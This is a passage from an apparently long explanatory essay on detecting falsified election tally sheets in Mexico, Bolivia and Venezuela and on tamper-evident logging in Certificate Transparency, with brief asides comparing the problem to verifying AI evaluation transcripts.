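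He then ran the program on the rest of the archive. It flagged about 30% of the sheets, or some 16,000. The rate ranged from under 3% in Mexico City to 66% in the small state of Tlaxcala, and most of the flagged sheets came from the south.

For comparison, Cantú ran the same program on tally sheets from Mexico's 2015 legislative election. By then the authorities chose poll workers by lottery and put pictures of the sheets online within a day, and he saw no reason to doubt the count. The program flagged 5% of the sheets. Many of those images were badly aligned on the website, so the cropped pictures included printed parts of the form.

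### Correcting for the program's mistakes

The share of flagged sheets is not quite the share of altered sheets, because the program misses some alterations and flags some clean sheets. If *p* is the true share of altered sheets, the program should flag 85% of *p* and 7% of the rest:

0.30 = 0.85*p* + 0.07(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives (0.30 − 0.07) / (0.85 − 0.07) ≈ 0.29, which is close to the flagged share of 0.30 because the false alarms and the missed alterations almost cancel out. About 15,700 sheets would have been altered, and roughly one flagged sheet in six would be a false alarm.

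This estimate assumes that the program had the same error rates across the archive as on the labelled images. That can't be true everywhere. In Mexico City it flagged fewer than 3% of the sheets, so its false-alarm rate there must have been below 3%, not the 7% found on the labelled images. Different error rates would change the estimate.

| False alarms on clean sheets | Alterations missed | Estimated share altered |
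|---|---|---|
| 7% (labelled images) | 15% | 29% |
| 5% (as in 2015) | 15% | 31% |
| 3% (the most that Mexico City allows) | 15% | 33% |
| 15% | 15% | 21% |
| 7% | 40% | 43% |

The last row may be closer to the truth than it looks. Cantú chose blatant alterations for his examples, and a program that catches 85% of those would probably catch a smaller share of careful ones. It also could not detect stuffed ballot boxes or sheets that somebody had replaced entirely. Among unflagged sheets on which Salinas had over 90% of the vote, only two in five carried an opposition signature, which suggests that some of them were fraudulent too. Cantú calls his figure a lower limit for these reasons.

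The program could also have flagged too many sheets. Many of the altered examples came from particular districts, and the random splits could put sheets from the same district into both the training and the test images. The program might then have learned to recognize a district's ink or paper instead of forgeries, which would make its measured accuracy on the labelled images too high. The 2015 comparison only partly addresses this problem, because it used different forms. Still, if no sheets had been altered in 1988, the program would have to have wrongly flagged 30% of the sheets, six times its false-alarm rate in 2015.

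### Who gained and who had signed

The candidates' results on flagged sheets differed from their results on the others more than they should have if the program had only found clumsy handwriting.

| | Unflagged sheets | Flagged sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas | 47% (mean) | 65% (median) |
| Cárdenas | 33% (median) | 10% (median) |

On the flagged sheets, the most common result for Salinas was close to 100% of the vote.

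The ballot for Congress provides a second clue. Voters received both ballots at the same polling station, so a district's total votes for president and for deputies should be close. In some districts they were far apart, and wherever the gap was large, the presidential total was higher. Puebla's eighth district, where Salinas had 103.2% of Cárdenas's remainder, recorded about 50,000 votes for deputies and more than 100,000 for president. The program flagged 70% of the sheets there. The Cámara de Diputados credited Salinas with 90,453 votes in the district, many more than the number of people who seem to have voted for any deputy.

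Cantú found that the program was about five percentage points more likely to flag a sheet as altered if no opposition representative had signed it, even after he controlled for how rural the district was and how well the PRI had done there in 1985. A forger was less likely to be caught if nobody outside the PRI held a copy. Molinar and Weldon had similarly argued in 1990 that Mexico's official results partly measured the opposition's ability to limit fraud.

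The five-point effect is modest, though. Many flagged sheets did carry an opposition signature, and a carbon copy in a party office evidently did not stop officials who controlled the council and published no results by polling station. Governors seem to have mattered more. The chance of alteration was about 17% higher in states whose governor had previously won an election, and it was also higher where the governor belonged to Salinas's political circle. Cantú takes this as a sign that governors with the skill or the motive organized the changes. He found no link between alterations and places where the PRI was running a union leader for Congress, which gave it more people at the polling stations. This is some evidence that the changes were made later, at the district councils.

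That evidence is indirect. The program can detect that a number has changed but not when, and poll workers or couriers could have altered a sheet before it reached the council.

### Could honest mistakes explain it?

Tally sheets often contain errors even in clean elections. *The Quality of Vote Tallies* (Challú, Seira and Simpser, 2020) examined five national contests in Mexico between 2009 and 2015 and found arithmetic inconsistencies in more than 40% of the sheets, such as party votes that did not add up to the written total, or a number of voters that did not match the number of ballots.

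The researchers then tested whether any party gained from the discrepancies. One extra vote for a party was generally associated with hundreds or thousands of votes' worth of discrepancies. Polling stations with party representatives had about as many errors as those without. If local party machines were responsible, places with many errors in one election would be expected to have many in the next, but they generally did not. *The Quality of Vote Tallies* traces the errors to less educated poll workers, heavier workloads and more complicated sheets. The researchers say their tests rule out some kinds of manipulation but not all.

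Kenya's 2013 presidential election offers a closer comparison, because researchers also used neural networks to read its forms. Uhuru Kenyatta avoided a runoff by fewer than 10,000 votes out of more than 12 million, and the opposition went to court with lists of irregular forms. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Warner, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examined forms from about 30,000 polling stations for edited totals, missing signatures, missing stamps and poor documents. Irregular forms were common, but on average they had no relationship with turnout, vote shares or winning margins. A local monitoring group had sent election observers to randomly chosen stations, and their presence made no difference either. The researchers suspect that overworked officials, rather than organized fraud, caused the irregularities.

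Mexico's disputed 2006 election supports the same conclusion. Supporters of the losing candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, presented tally sheets with obvious inconsistencies. The Los Angeles Times article *Harvest of Discord From a Rural Tally* reports that a review of sheets from one rural area found plenty of sloppy arithmetic but no evidence of fraud. *Statistical Analysis of the Presidential Election in 2006* concludes that the national result was reliable despite the errors.

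These studies are a good reason not to treat a messy form as proof of anything. They do less damage to Cantú's findings, because he was looking for altered numbers. In the 2015 election, Challú and colleagues found arithmetic problems at 30.5% of polling stations, while Cantú's program flagged 5% of sheets, so it evidently did not flag most bad sums as alterations. The flagged sheets in Mexico also heavily favored one candidate, whereas irregular forms in Kenya had no relationship with the result.

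However, the flagged sheets could have favoured Salinas for another reason. The PRI was strongest in the countryside. If rural poll workers had less schooling, they probably made and corrected more mistakes, and their sheets would have been both messier and better for Salinas without any fraud. Cantú's comparison of vote shares does not account for this. His analysis of which sheets were altered accounts for rural districts and PRI strength, but it doesn't measure how many votes any candidate gained. Comparing flagged and unflagged sheets from neighbouring polling stations would be a better test.

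Mistakes in rural areas may well explain some of the flagged sheets, but they can't easily explain a *mil* ("thousand") in a second handwriting, sheets that contradicted the parties' copies, or a district with twice as many votes for president as for Congress. The evidence that sheets were altered on a large scale in Salinas's favour is strong, though the 30% figure is less certain.

### Salinas's defence

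Salinas answered his critics in a 2002 memoir, which Cantú quotes. He argued that the official result came from adding up the tally sheets, and that poll workers had completed 72% of them in front of opposition representatives. The sheets were in the National Archive for anyone to check. He wrote that they proved the election was "fully documented".

The first claim holds up well. When Cantú added up the archived sheets, he got nearly the announced result.

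| | Archived sheets | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Cárdenas | 29.2% | 31.1% |
| Clouthier | 17.9% | 17.1% |

The archive's total does not exactly match the official count. It is missing more than a thousand polling stations, yet it gives Clouthier about 2,000 more votes. But the differences are small, and Salinas did slightly worse in the official count than in the sheets. The comparison shows no sign that the ministry in Mexico City added millions of votes at the end.

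The claim about representatives is weaker than it sounds because a sheet counts towards the 72% if any opposition party was present. The PAN signed about half of the sheets and Cárdenas's coalition signed 47%, so his side had no signature, and probably no copy, for most of them. Also, a representative who watched a poll worker write 232 could not vouch for the 1,422 that appeared four days later.

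Cantú's answer to Salinas is that officials altered the tally sheets before or while adding them up, so a correct sum reproduced the false figures. Some officials could also, in principle, have padded a district total first and then altered the sheets to fit. In either case, agreement between the sheets and the total is no evidence that the sheets were accurate.

This limits what better record-keeping in the capital could have achieved. Suppose the ministry had kept a tamper-evident log of every figure in the order it arrived, and had given each party a copy. The log would have answered many of the questions about election night. But if a district council had sent in 1,422 instead of 232, the log would have preserved the 1,422. To protect the 232, somebody outside the PRI had to secure the number at the polling station, before the sheet left the room.

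The carbon copies did this wherever a party had someone present. They failed as a national safeguard because they were scattered among rival parties and covered only some polling stations, and because there were no published station-by-station results to compare them with. The same problem arises in an AI evaluation if a developer hashes the table of scores but not the transcripts as the model produces them. Anyone could later confirm that the table had not changed, but not that it matched what the model did.

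### Who would have won

Cantú's study identifies tally sheets that somebody probably altered, but it does not recover the original numbers or establish who would have won an honest count. He warns against treating every vote on a flagged sheet as false. Many of those sheets came from places where Salinas may have won anyway.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Salinas's official lead over Cárdenas was about 3.7 million votes, so alterations on the 16,000 flagged sheets would have had to add an average of about 230 votes per sheet to account for it. Witnesses reported much larger changes, but they had good reason to report the worst ones. The average sheet in the archive gives Salinas only 174 votes, so the average alteration would have had to exceed his average total. If officials moved votes from Cárdenas to Salinas, each vote moved would change the margin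 by two, and the necessary change could be as low as 115 votes per sheet. Stuffed ballot boxes and replaced sheets would add to the fraud without adding to the number of flagged sheets.

Salinas also did well on the sheets the program did not flag, averaging 47%. This is weak evidence that he was ahead, since those sheets include undetected fraud and the average gives a village polling station the same weight as a crowded city one.

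Cárdenas maintains that he won with about 41% of the vote to Salinas's 36%, citing later studies that he does not name. His estimate is very close to the result from the 30,000 polling stations with individual figures. He argued that the outcome hardly ever changes once more than half of the stations have reported. That is true if the remaining stations resemble the first ones. In 1988 the missing stations were probably more rural, friendlier to the PRI, and easier to cheat in. Recounting the ballots from a random sample of them could have separated real PRI support from fraud, and this was still possible until 1992.

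## Later elections in which others held copies of the tallies

By the time Congress burned the 1988 ballots, Mexico had a new agency to run its elections, the Federal Electoral Institute. The interior minister chaired its council until a 1996 reform made the institute independent of the government. The National Electoral Institute (INE) replaced it in 2014.

Mexico now publishes images of its tally sheets, giving outsiders the station-by-station results that the opposition lacked in 1988. Disputed elections in Bolivia in 2019 and Venezuela in 2024 show that such records can make a big difference but can do little if the government ignores them.

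### Mexico puts the sheets online

The new institute ran its first presidential election in 1994. The Los Angeles Times reported a survey of 4,790 Mexicans in which 63% expected the computer system to alter, ignore or switch votes. Officials bought a tally system with several backups and decided to announce nothing until 15% of polling stations had reported. The delay would make the first figures less lopsided, since cities report early, but it would not let anyone check them.

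INE's Preliminary Electoral Results Programme (PREP) gives outsiders much more. It has no legal force, and the official result comes from the district counts. Poll workers set aside one copy of each tally sheet for PREP. In some places they photograph it with a phone at the polling station and send the picture to INE before the papers go to the district office. Two people then type in the numbers independently to catch errors. USMEX (2024), a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, notes that anyone can look up the handwritten sheet online and that party representatives can compare it with their own copies.

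A public photograph of the tally sheet, taken at the polling station, addresses the main weakness of the 1988 count. If a district official later changes 232 votes to 1,422, the sheet will no longer match the photograph.

Each picture also has a published hash. Instructions from INE (2015) explain how to use it:

1. Download the picture of a polling station's tally sheet.
2. Open it in a free program that computes SHA-256 hashes.
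3. Download the PREP database and compare the result with the code listed for that sheet.

INE (2016) included the hash in its rules for PREP, giving SHA-256 and the older MD5 as examples. MD5 is a poor choice because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. Mexico City's electoral institute also required a hash for each picture in its 2024 local election, according to IECM's *Proceso Técnico*.

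INE publishes both the pictures and the hashes, so if somebody there replaced a picture and its hash together, only a person who had downloaded the database earlier would notice. This is a good reason to agree with INE (2023) that the downloadable database is one of the features that give PREP the most certainty. Parties, newspapers and universities can keep copies that INE can't edit.

PREP is not complete either. According to INE's *Elecciones Federales 2024* (2025), INE expected 170,648 tally sheets in the 2024 federal election, entered data from 162,517 and counted 159,004, or 93.2% of those expected. So 8,131 sheets were never entered, and another 3,513 were entered but not counted. Readers can see the gap because INE publishes the number of sheets it expected.

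### Bolivia's interrupted count

Bolivia voted on 20 October 2019. President Evo Morales needed to beat the runner-up, Carlos Mesa, by ten points to avoid a second round. At 7:50 p.m. the electoral authority announced that it had counted about 83% of the vote and that Morales led by 7.87 points. It then unexpectedly stopped publishing updates for almost 24 hours. When it resumed, Morales led by 10.15 points, and his final margin was 10.57 points.

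Critics accused the government of using the pause to tamper with the results. The government said it had never planned to finish the preliminary count, and others blamed incompetence. The Organization of American States (OAS), which had observers in the country, expressed "deep concern and surprise" the next day. Three weeks after the vote, the OAS said in a preliminary audit that the trend in the last 5% of the count was highly unlikely. Morales agreed that afternoon to hold a new election, but within hours the heads of the army and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. In its final report, the OAS attributed his first-round victory to "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count".

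Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022) reanalyzed the data in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* and found no such surge. Their argument depends on how Bolivia processed its tally sheets. A worker at each voting place photographed the sheets and sent them in with a phone app. Staff at a central office picked waiting sheets at random and verified each one before it entered the count. Verification stopped at about 8:07 p.m. and resumed the next day, but sheets kept arriving during the pause.

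This procedure can create a jump without any fraud. Suppose ten sheets arrive in order, and Ana's share of the vote rises steadily from 41% on the first to 50% on the tenth. Staff verify the first five, ending on 45%, and stop for the night. In the morning they pick at random from the other five, which average 48%, so Ana's share seems to jump three points overnight.

Morales's share rose as the evening went on. He was more popular among voters with less schooling. Bolivia picks its poll workers by lottery from the voters at each table, so where voters had less schooling, the poll workers probably did too, and probably took a little longer to count. Small delays mattered because more than 97% of the 34,555 sheets arrived within four and a half hours. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay could move a sheet from the 36th percentile of arrivals to the 46th. When Idrobo and colleagues accounted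 for education, region and how rural each place was, most of the upward trend disappeared.

The OAS had also made technical mistakes. To look for a jump in Morales's share, it averaged the results of neighbouring sheets on each side of the 95% mark, a method that misleads when the share is already rising. If his share on successive sheets is 48, 49 and 50 just before the mark and 51, 52 and 53 just after it, the averages are 49 and 52, which suggests a jump of three points when the share rose by only one at the mark. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the jump disappeared.

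In another graph, based on the slower official count, the OAS had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m. David Rosnick, another researcher, spotted the error after the OAS released its working materials.

The new estimate of the jump at the 95% mark was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. This is consistent with no jump, but the interval is wide. A jump of 7.3 points that lasted through the final 5% of the count, entirely at Mesa's expense, would have added about 0.7 points to Morales's lead, more than the 0.57 points by which he cleared the threshold. So this test alone can't rule out fraud that decided the election, though it removes the evidence the OAS had offered for it.

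Other researchers still disagree. Mebane (2019), using a different statistical model, estimated that some votes were fraudulent but too few to decide the result. Escobari and Hoover's *Late-Arriving Votes and Electoral Fraud* (2024) argues that late results do show fraud. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez's reply, *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024), objects that one of its main comparisons required two sets of results to have been moving in parallel before the shutdown, when they were already converging. The reply does not claim to show that the election was clean. The OAS audit also raised other concerns, which a study of late votes cannot settle.

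Still, outsiders could recheck Bolivia's count sheet by sheet and find mistakes in the auditors' work, which nobody outside the ministry could have done for Mexico in 1988. But the checking took too long. Morales left office within three weeks, and the full rebuttal was published in 2022. The halt in Bolivia's preliminary count had made a late change in the lead look like theft before anyone could examine it. The electoral authority might have avoided some of the suspicion by announcing before the vote when that count would stop.

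Idrobo and colleagues use the term "early-count mirage" for the mistaken belief that an early lead will last unless somebody cheats. They found this belief in Mexico in 2006, when López Obrador complained that his margin had shrunk inexplicably overnight. The mirage is also a reason to be cautious about Cárdenas's early lead in 1988.

### Venezuela's missing results

Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro sought a third term on 28 July 2024. His main opponent was Edmundo González, a retired diplomat backed by the opposition leader María Corina Machado. Party representatives could watch the progress of the transmissions from a control room, but only three officials of the National Electoral Council (CNE) could see the votes. Shortly after midnight, with 80% of results in, the CNE declared Maduro the winner by 51.2% to 44.2%. Five days after the vote, it updated the result to 51.9% to 43.1%.

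The CNE did not publish results by polling station, which it blamed on a cyberattack against its website. The Carter Center (2025), a US organization that had observers in the country, pointed out that the CNE could have given the parties the results on a flash drive. The CNE also cancelled all three audits scheduled for after the vote. In one, auditors would have compared the votes stored in a random sample of voting machines with the central totals and the paper records.

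The first announcement gave 5,150,092 votes to Maduro, 4,445,978 to González and 462,704 to the other candidates, for a total of 10,058,774. Multiplying that total by 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% and rounding to the nearest vote gives exactly those three numbers. Real totals would match one-decimal percentages this closely about once in 100 million elections. This strongly suggests that the published votes did not come directly from adding up polling-station counts. It doesn't prove that anyone invented the percentages, because an official may have had only the total and the rounded percentages and calculated the votes from them.

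The opposition had prepared for this. Venezuelans vote on a touchscreen machine, which prints a paper slip for the voter to check and put in a box. When voting ends, the machine prints a tally sheet, and party representatives are entitled to a copy. ABC News reported that the opposition had trained 90,000 representatives to get their copy before the machine sent its result to the CNE and to scan the sheet's QR code with a custom-made app. Some officials turned representatives away or refused them copies. Even so, the opposition posted sheets from 24,532 of the 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7%. Coverage ranged from 54% in the state of Amazonas to 97% in Táchira.

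| | Opposition's sheets | Same sheets, plus every registered voter at the missing stations voting for Maduro | CNE, 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| González | 7,156,462 (67.1%) | 7,156,462 (50.3%) | 43.1% |
| Maduro | 3,241,461 (30.4%) | 6,818,005 (47.9%) | 51.9% |

The middle column shows a worst-case test by the Carter Center. González led by 3,915,001 votes on the sheets, and the missing stations had only 3,576,544 registered voters, so Maduro could not have caught up even if all of those voters had chosen him. An incomplete set of tally sheets is enough to identify the winner if the lead is larger than the number of voters registered at the missing stations.

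The test depends on the size of the voter roll. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024), by the Colombian election observer group MOE, gives a roll with about 299,000 more voters than the one the Carter Center used, including 69,211 abroad. Adding all of these extra voters to Maduro's total as well would still leave González almost 40,000 votes ahead. Cárdenas's coalition could not have attempted a similar test in 1988 because it had results for about a third of the vote.

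### Were the Venezuelan sheets real?

All of this holds only if the sheets are genuine, and the government claimed the opposition had forged them. The Carter Center's team examined original copies and found that they were printed on the CNE's security paper and had the signatures of poll workers and party representatives, a hash at the top and a digital signature at the bottom. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

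Outsiders cannot confirm that a tally sheet is real from the hash alone. Caracas Chronicles' *Falsifying Vote Tallies is Very Hard. Here’s Why* (2024) presents the hash's 32 characters as a way to do so, but anyone can print 32 characters on a sheet. The machine computes the hash from its own electronic record of the votes, so a full check requires that record, and the CNE had the machines.

Other evidence was harder to fake. The pictures varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of people using their own phones. A Venezuelan fact-checking group found that the sheets matched photos and videos that people had posted on or soon after election night. A forger would have had to invent results for more than 24,000 polling stations, with signatures from real people, and begin posting them the day after the vote.

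The Carter Center also compared 100 randomly chosen sheets with the opposition's spreadsheet and found no errors. If 3% of the entries had been wrong, the sample would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one error. This tested whether the data had been typed in correctly, not whether the sheets were genuine. The news agency AP separately extracted the data from 96% of the pictures it received and found the rest too poor to read.

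The best evidence may be that neither Maduro's party nor the CNE produced any genuine tally sheets that contradicted the opposition's. The party's representatives had also been at the polling stations and were entitled to the same copies. A few hundred contradictory sheets would have discredited the opposition's case. A Carter Center expert told the OAS in October that the ruling party and others "know the truth", CBS News reported.

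Maduro nevertheless stayed in office. The supreme court reviewed papers from the CNE without admitting the opposition's representatives or publishing its method, and upheld the official result on 22 August. González fled to Spain two weeks later.

### Checking the result instead of the software

Venezuela's voting software had received an unusually careful review. In 2021, ten academics representing the government and the opposition read it line by line over six weeks, and in 2024 experts checked the changes. In Mexico, INE reported that a university team had examined the code of PREP 2021 and tried to break into the system. Reviews like these can find bugs and weak points, but they can't show that officials later announced the numbers the software produced.

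Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of the US standards agency NIST, suggested a different approach (Rivest and Wack 2006). They called a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed bug or unnoticed tampering in its software cannot undetectably change the outcome. In *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) tests a system by supposing that a cheat can secretly replace any of its software. The system fails if the cheat can then change the winner without leaving evidence. A touchscreen machine with no paper record fails this test, but a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because people can count the ballots again.

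The definition rules out only undetectable errors, so the scanner passes even if nobody ever recounts the ballots, provided that a recount would reveal the error. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without holding a new election.

Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, object that this definition doesn't say who has to detect the error or whether they can prove it. If a voter touches Ana's name and the machine prints Bruno's, the voter knows something is wrong. But nobody else saw the screen, so an official can't tell whether the machine malfunctioned or the voter is mistaken or lying.

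They therefore propose two further tests. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault makes the outcome wrong, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome can't be trusted. It is defensible if, whenever the outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is right, whatever else went wrong. If a system isn't defensible, a sore loser can allege a malfunction and officials can't convincingly show that the outcome was right.

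Appel and colleagues think touchscreen machines that print a paper record fail all of these tests, although Rivest had counted them as software-independent. Venezuela's machines are close to this type, but voters put the slips in the box themselves, so the machine can't swap a slip after the voter has looked at it. The dispute in Venezuela was over the national total, not the machines, in which the opposition had publicly expressed confidence. The printed sheets made that total contestable.

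If Maduro had really won, the CNE could have defended the result by publishing the figures for each station. It could also have allowed a risk-limiting audit, in which people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the sample strongly supports the announced winner or they have counted every ballot. With a 5% risk limit, a wrong outcome has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit. When the computer count is accurate, the most efficient design needs a sample of about seven divided by the margin as a fraction, which is about 80 ballots for Maduro's official lead of 8.8 points and 700 for a one-point lead. Other designs need more ballots, and all of them depend on someone having kept the ballot boxes secure.

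An AI developer that publishes a score but keeps the transcripts private has the same problem as the CNE, even if the score is right. Outsiders can't prove the score wrong, and the developer can't convincingly answer a former employee who says it is. Spot checks of randomly chosen transcripts could help, as long as the developer can't alter the collection after learning which ones the checkers want. But Venezuela's opposition got its copies at the polling stations, before the CNE had announced anything, whereas outsiders are usually not present to copy the records when a developer tests its own model.

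## How a tamper-evident log works: the case of web certificates

In June 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, which is a company that issues certificates for websites. A certificate is a small file that links a website's name to its public key. The certificate authority signs the file, and browsers check the signature before treating a connection as secure. Someone who has a false certificate for google.com and can redirect people's internet traffic can pose as Google and read their email.

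DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August, somebody published a false certificate for Google's sites that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

The security firm Fox-IT tried to find out how many more there were. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), explains why it couldn't. The hacker had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates, and DigiNotar generally kept its logs on them. The investigators found signs of tampering, so although a suspicious log entry was a clue, the absence of one proved nothing. For one server, the best evidence was DigiNotar's report that the smartcard needed to activate the server's signing key had been in a vault the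 whole time.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out others. Fox-IT's *Interim Report* had already noted that the serial number of the false Google certificate did not appear in DigiNotar's records. The only safe course was to stop trusting all certificates the affected servers had issued, including those for Dutch government services. The attack drove DigiNotar into bankruptcy, according to *Operation Black Tulip* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

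In both the DigiNotar case and Mexico's 1988 election, the only full record was on a computer that outsiders had no reason to trust, although DigiNotar was the victim of the tampering and Mexico's Interior Ministry was suspected of it.

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates that authorities issue. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the original design, which lets readers check the logs without trusting the companies that run them.

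### Chaining hashes together

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Software hashes the first entry, then hashes the result together with the second entry, then hashes that result together with the third, and so on. The latest hash depends on every entry so far and on their order.

Suppose DigiNotar had kept such a chain and emailed the latest hash to an auditor every evening. If the hacker had deleted a 10 July entry a week later, every hash from that point on would have changed. The hacker could have recomputed the chain on DigiNotar's servers, but it would not have matched the hashes in the auditor's inbox.

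Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking hashes in 1991 to prove when a document had existed. Later that decade, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey used hash chains to stop an attacker who took over a computer from secretly rewriting log entries made before the break-in. Crosby and Wallach assumed in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that the log's owner might be dishonest from the start.

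Chains are slow to check because a reader has to follow every link from an old entry to the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach estimated that a chain might require 800 megabytes of data to prove that one entry was in a log of 80 million. Their design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed three kilobytes.

### From a chain to a tree

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Here is a tree for a log with eight certificates. A is the hash of the first certificate, B is the hash of the second, and AB is the hash of A and B joined.

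| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| One for each certificate | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| One for each pair | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| One for each group of four | ABCD, EFGH |
| Root | ABCDEFGH |

The root depends on all eight certificates. A reader who has the root and the third certificate needs only three more hashes, D, AB and EFGH, to check that the certificate is in the log:

1. Hash the certificate to get C.
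2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Hash ABCD with EFGH and compare the result with the root.

This is an inclusion proof. To fake one, the log's operator would have to find other data that produces the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256. Laurie and colleagues also add one prefix before hashing a certificate and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a certificate.

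Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 16 entries needs four hashes, one with 1,024 needs ten, and one with 1,048,576 needs 20. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 20 take up 640 bytes.

### Checking that nobody rewrote the past

An inclusion proof covers a single version of the log. To compare two versions, a reader needs a consistency proof, which shows that the newer version contains every entry in the older one, in the same order, with any new entries at the end.

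Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The log now has eight certificates, and the operator sends the reader ABCD, EF and GH. The reader hashes ABCD with EF and gets the old root. Then the reader hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and hashes ABCD with EFGH to get the new root.

Since the same ABCD and EF lead to both roots, the first six certificates can't have changed. If someone had replaced the third one, ABCD would be different in the new tree, and the operator couldn't find hashes that produced both roots. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. The reader can check the log's whole history this way without downloading it, but doesn't learn what the entries contain.

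### How the certificate logs use the tree

A certificate authority sends each certificate to a log, usually just before issuing it, and gets back a signed receipt. The receipt commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to the tree within a fixed time, usually 24 hours in the original design. The website presents the receipt with its certificate, and many browsers reject certificates without receipts from at least two logs.

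The log's operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which gives the current root, the number of entries and the time. Anyone can download the entries, recompute the root and compare it with the one in the checkpoint.

A certificate's presence in a log does not mean it is legitimate, so website owners, or monitoring services that work for them, have to check the new entries for certificates they never requested. Under this system, DigiNotar's hacker would have had to either log the false Google certificate, where Google could see it, or use an unlogged one that these browsers would reject.

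### Two histories from one log

The owner of a log can still cheat by keeping two trees. Suppose the trees have the same first seven entries, but the eighth is a false Google certificate in one and a harmless certificate in the other. The owner shows the tree with the false certificate to browsers in Iran and the other tree to Google. Both checkpoints have valid signatures, and both trees pass every inclusion and consistency check.

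From then on, the owner has to maintain both trees and keep their readers apart, because no consistency proof can connect a later version of one to the other. If a reader of the first tree compares checkpoints with a reader of the second, they will have two different roots for a log of the same size, both signed by the owner. Laurie and colleagues called this cryptographic proof of misbehaviour. They expected readers to exchange checkpoints, which they called gossip, but left the method for a later document.

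Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough witness signatures. Witnesses don't read the entries, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out, so a false certificate would not stop them from signing.

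The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose readers require two signatures out of three and one witness is working with the log's owner. The owner shows one history to the first honest witness and a conflicting history to the second. The dishonest witness signs both, so each history has two signatures. In general, if readers require *M* signatures from *N* witnesses, any two sets of signers share at least 2*M* − *N* members. An honest witness won't sign conflicting histories, so the owner needs at least 2*M* − *N* dishonest witnesses to get both accepted.

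| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for two histories |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 |

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda sets up a log for a service that looks up people's encryption keys. The log requires signatures from two of three witnesses, one of them run by Geomys, Valsorda's organization, which also runs the service. Geomys could therefore, in principle, show two histories without outside help, unless the people monitoring the log insisted on all three signatures. Valsorda recommends a similar safeguard for larger groups of witnesses, so that if ordinary users accept three signatures out of ten, monitors regularly get at least eight.

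Witnesses also need to be independent of each other. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small witness devices that trusted custodians hold but one team at Google operates, and says the network needs more independent operators. The certificate logs have weaker protection against split histories than Valsorda's log does, because they developed around monitoring and receipts instead of witness signatures.

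### Putting a date on a silence

A log may stop growing because there are no new certificates to add. Laurie and colleagues therefore required operators to provide, on request, a checkpoint no older than the maximum time allowed for adding a certificate. If there are no new entries, the operator signs the same root again with a new time. A missing checkpoint then means something has gone wrong, and the time on the last checkpoint shows when it happened.

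In 1988, witnesses' accounts of when the screens failed differed by as much as two or three hours. Suppose the ministry had promised each party a signed checkpoint every half hour. If it had signed one at 8 p.m. and none at 8:30, everyone would have known when it stopped reporting. If it had kept signing checkpoints that covered only seven polling stations, the engineer's slip of paper showing 1,025 at midnight would have shown that the ministry had signed a false statement.

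If the ministry had signed truthful checkpoints all night, the parties could have tested the 1,000 results it released at 5 a.m. They could have computed the root of those results and asked for a consistency proof linking that root to the midnight checkpoint. A valid proof would have shown that these were the first 1,000 results in the log. But the parties could not have told from a missing checkpoint whether the computer had crashed or somebody had switched it off.

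An operator can put a false time on a checkpoint, so it helps if witnesses date their signatures too. A witness that has signed a checkpoint with 900 entries will not later sign one with seven. Valsorda added a check of the witnesses' dates to the keyserver after realizing that the log's operator could hide new entries from monitors by giving them an old checkpoint.

Someone also has to notice when a checkpoint is late. In January 2026, the operators of a certificate log called Tuscolo2025h2 stopped signing checkpoints because the log's certificates had expired. Nobody complained for almost a week. Then the operators took the log offline, and Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service called Cert Spotter, objected within 20 minutes.

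In the discussion that followed, Valsorda asked why the old checkpoints had not set off the same alarms (Valsorda, 2026, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). Ayer guessed that no monitor still running checked for them. Cert Spotter didn't, partly because a malicious operator could pass such a check by continuing to sign the old root with a new time. Comparing checkpoints with other readers would expose this, but Ayer thought Google's checkpoint feed was too unreliable.

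### False entries and unread logs

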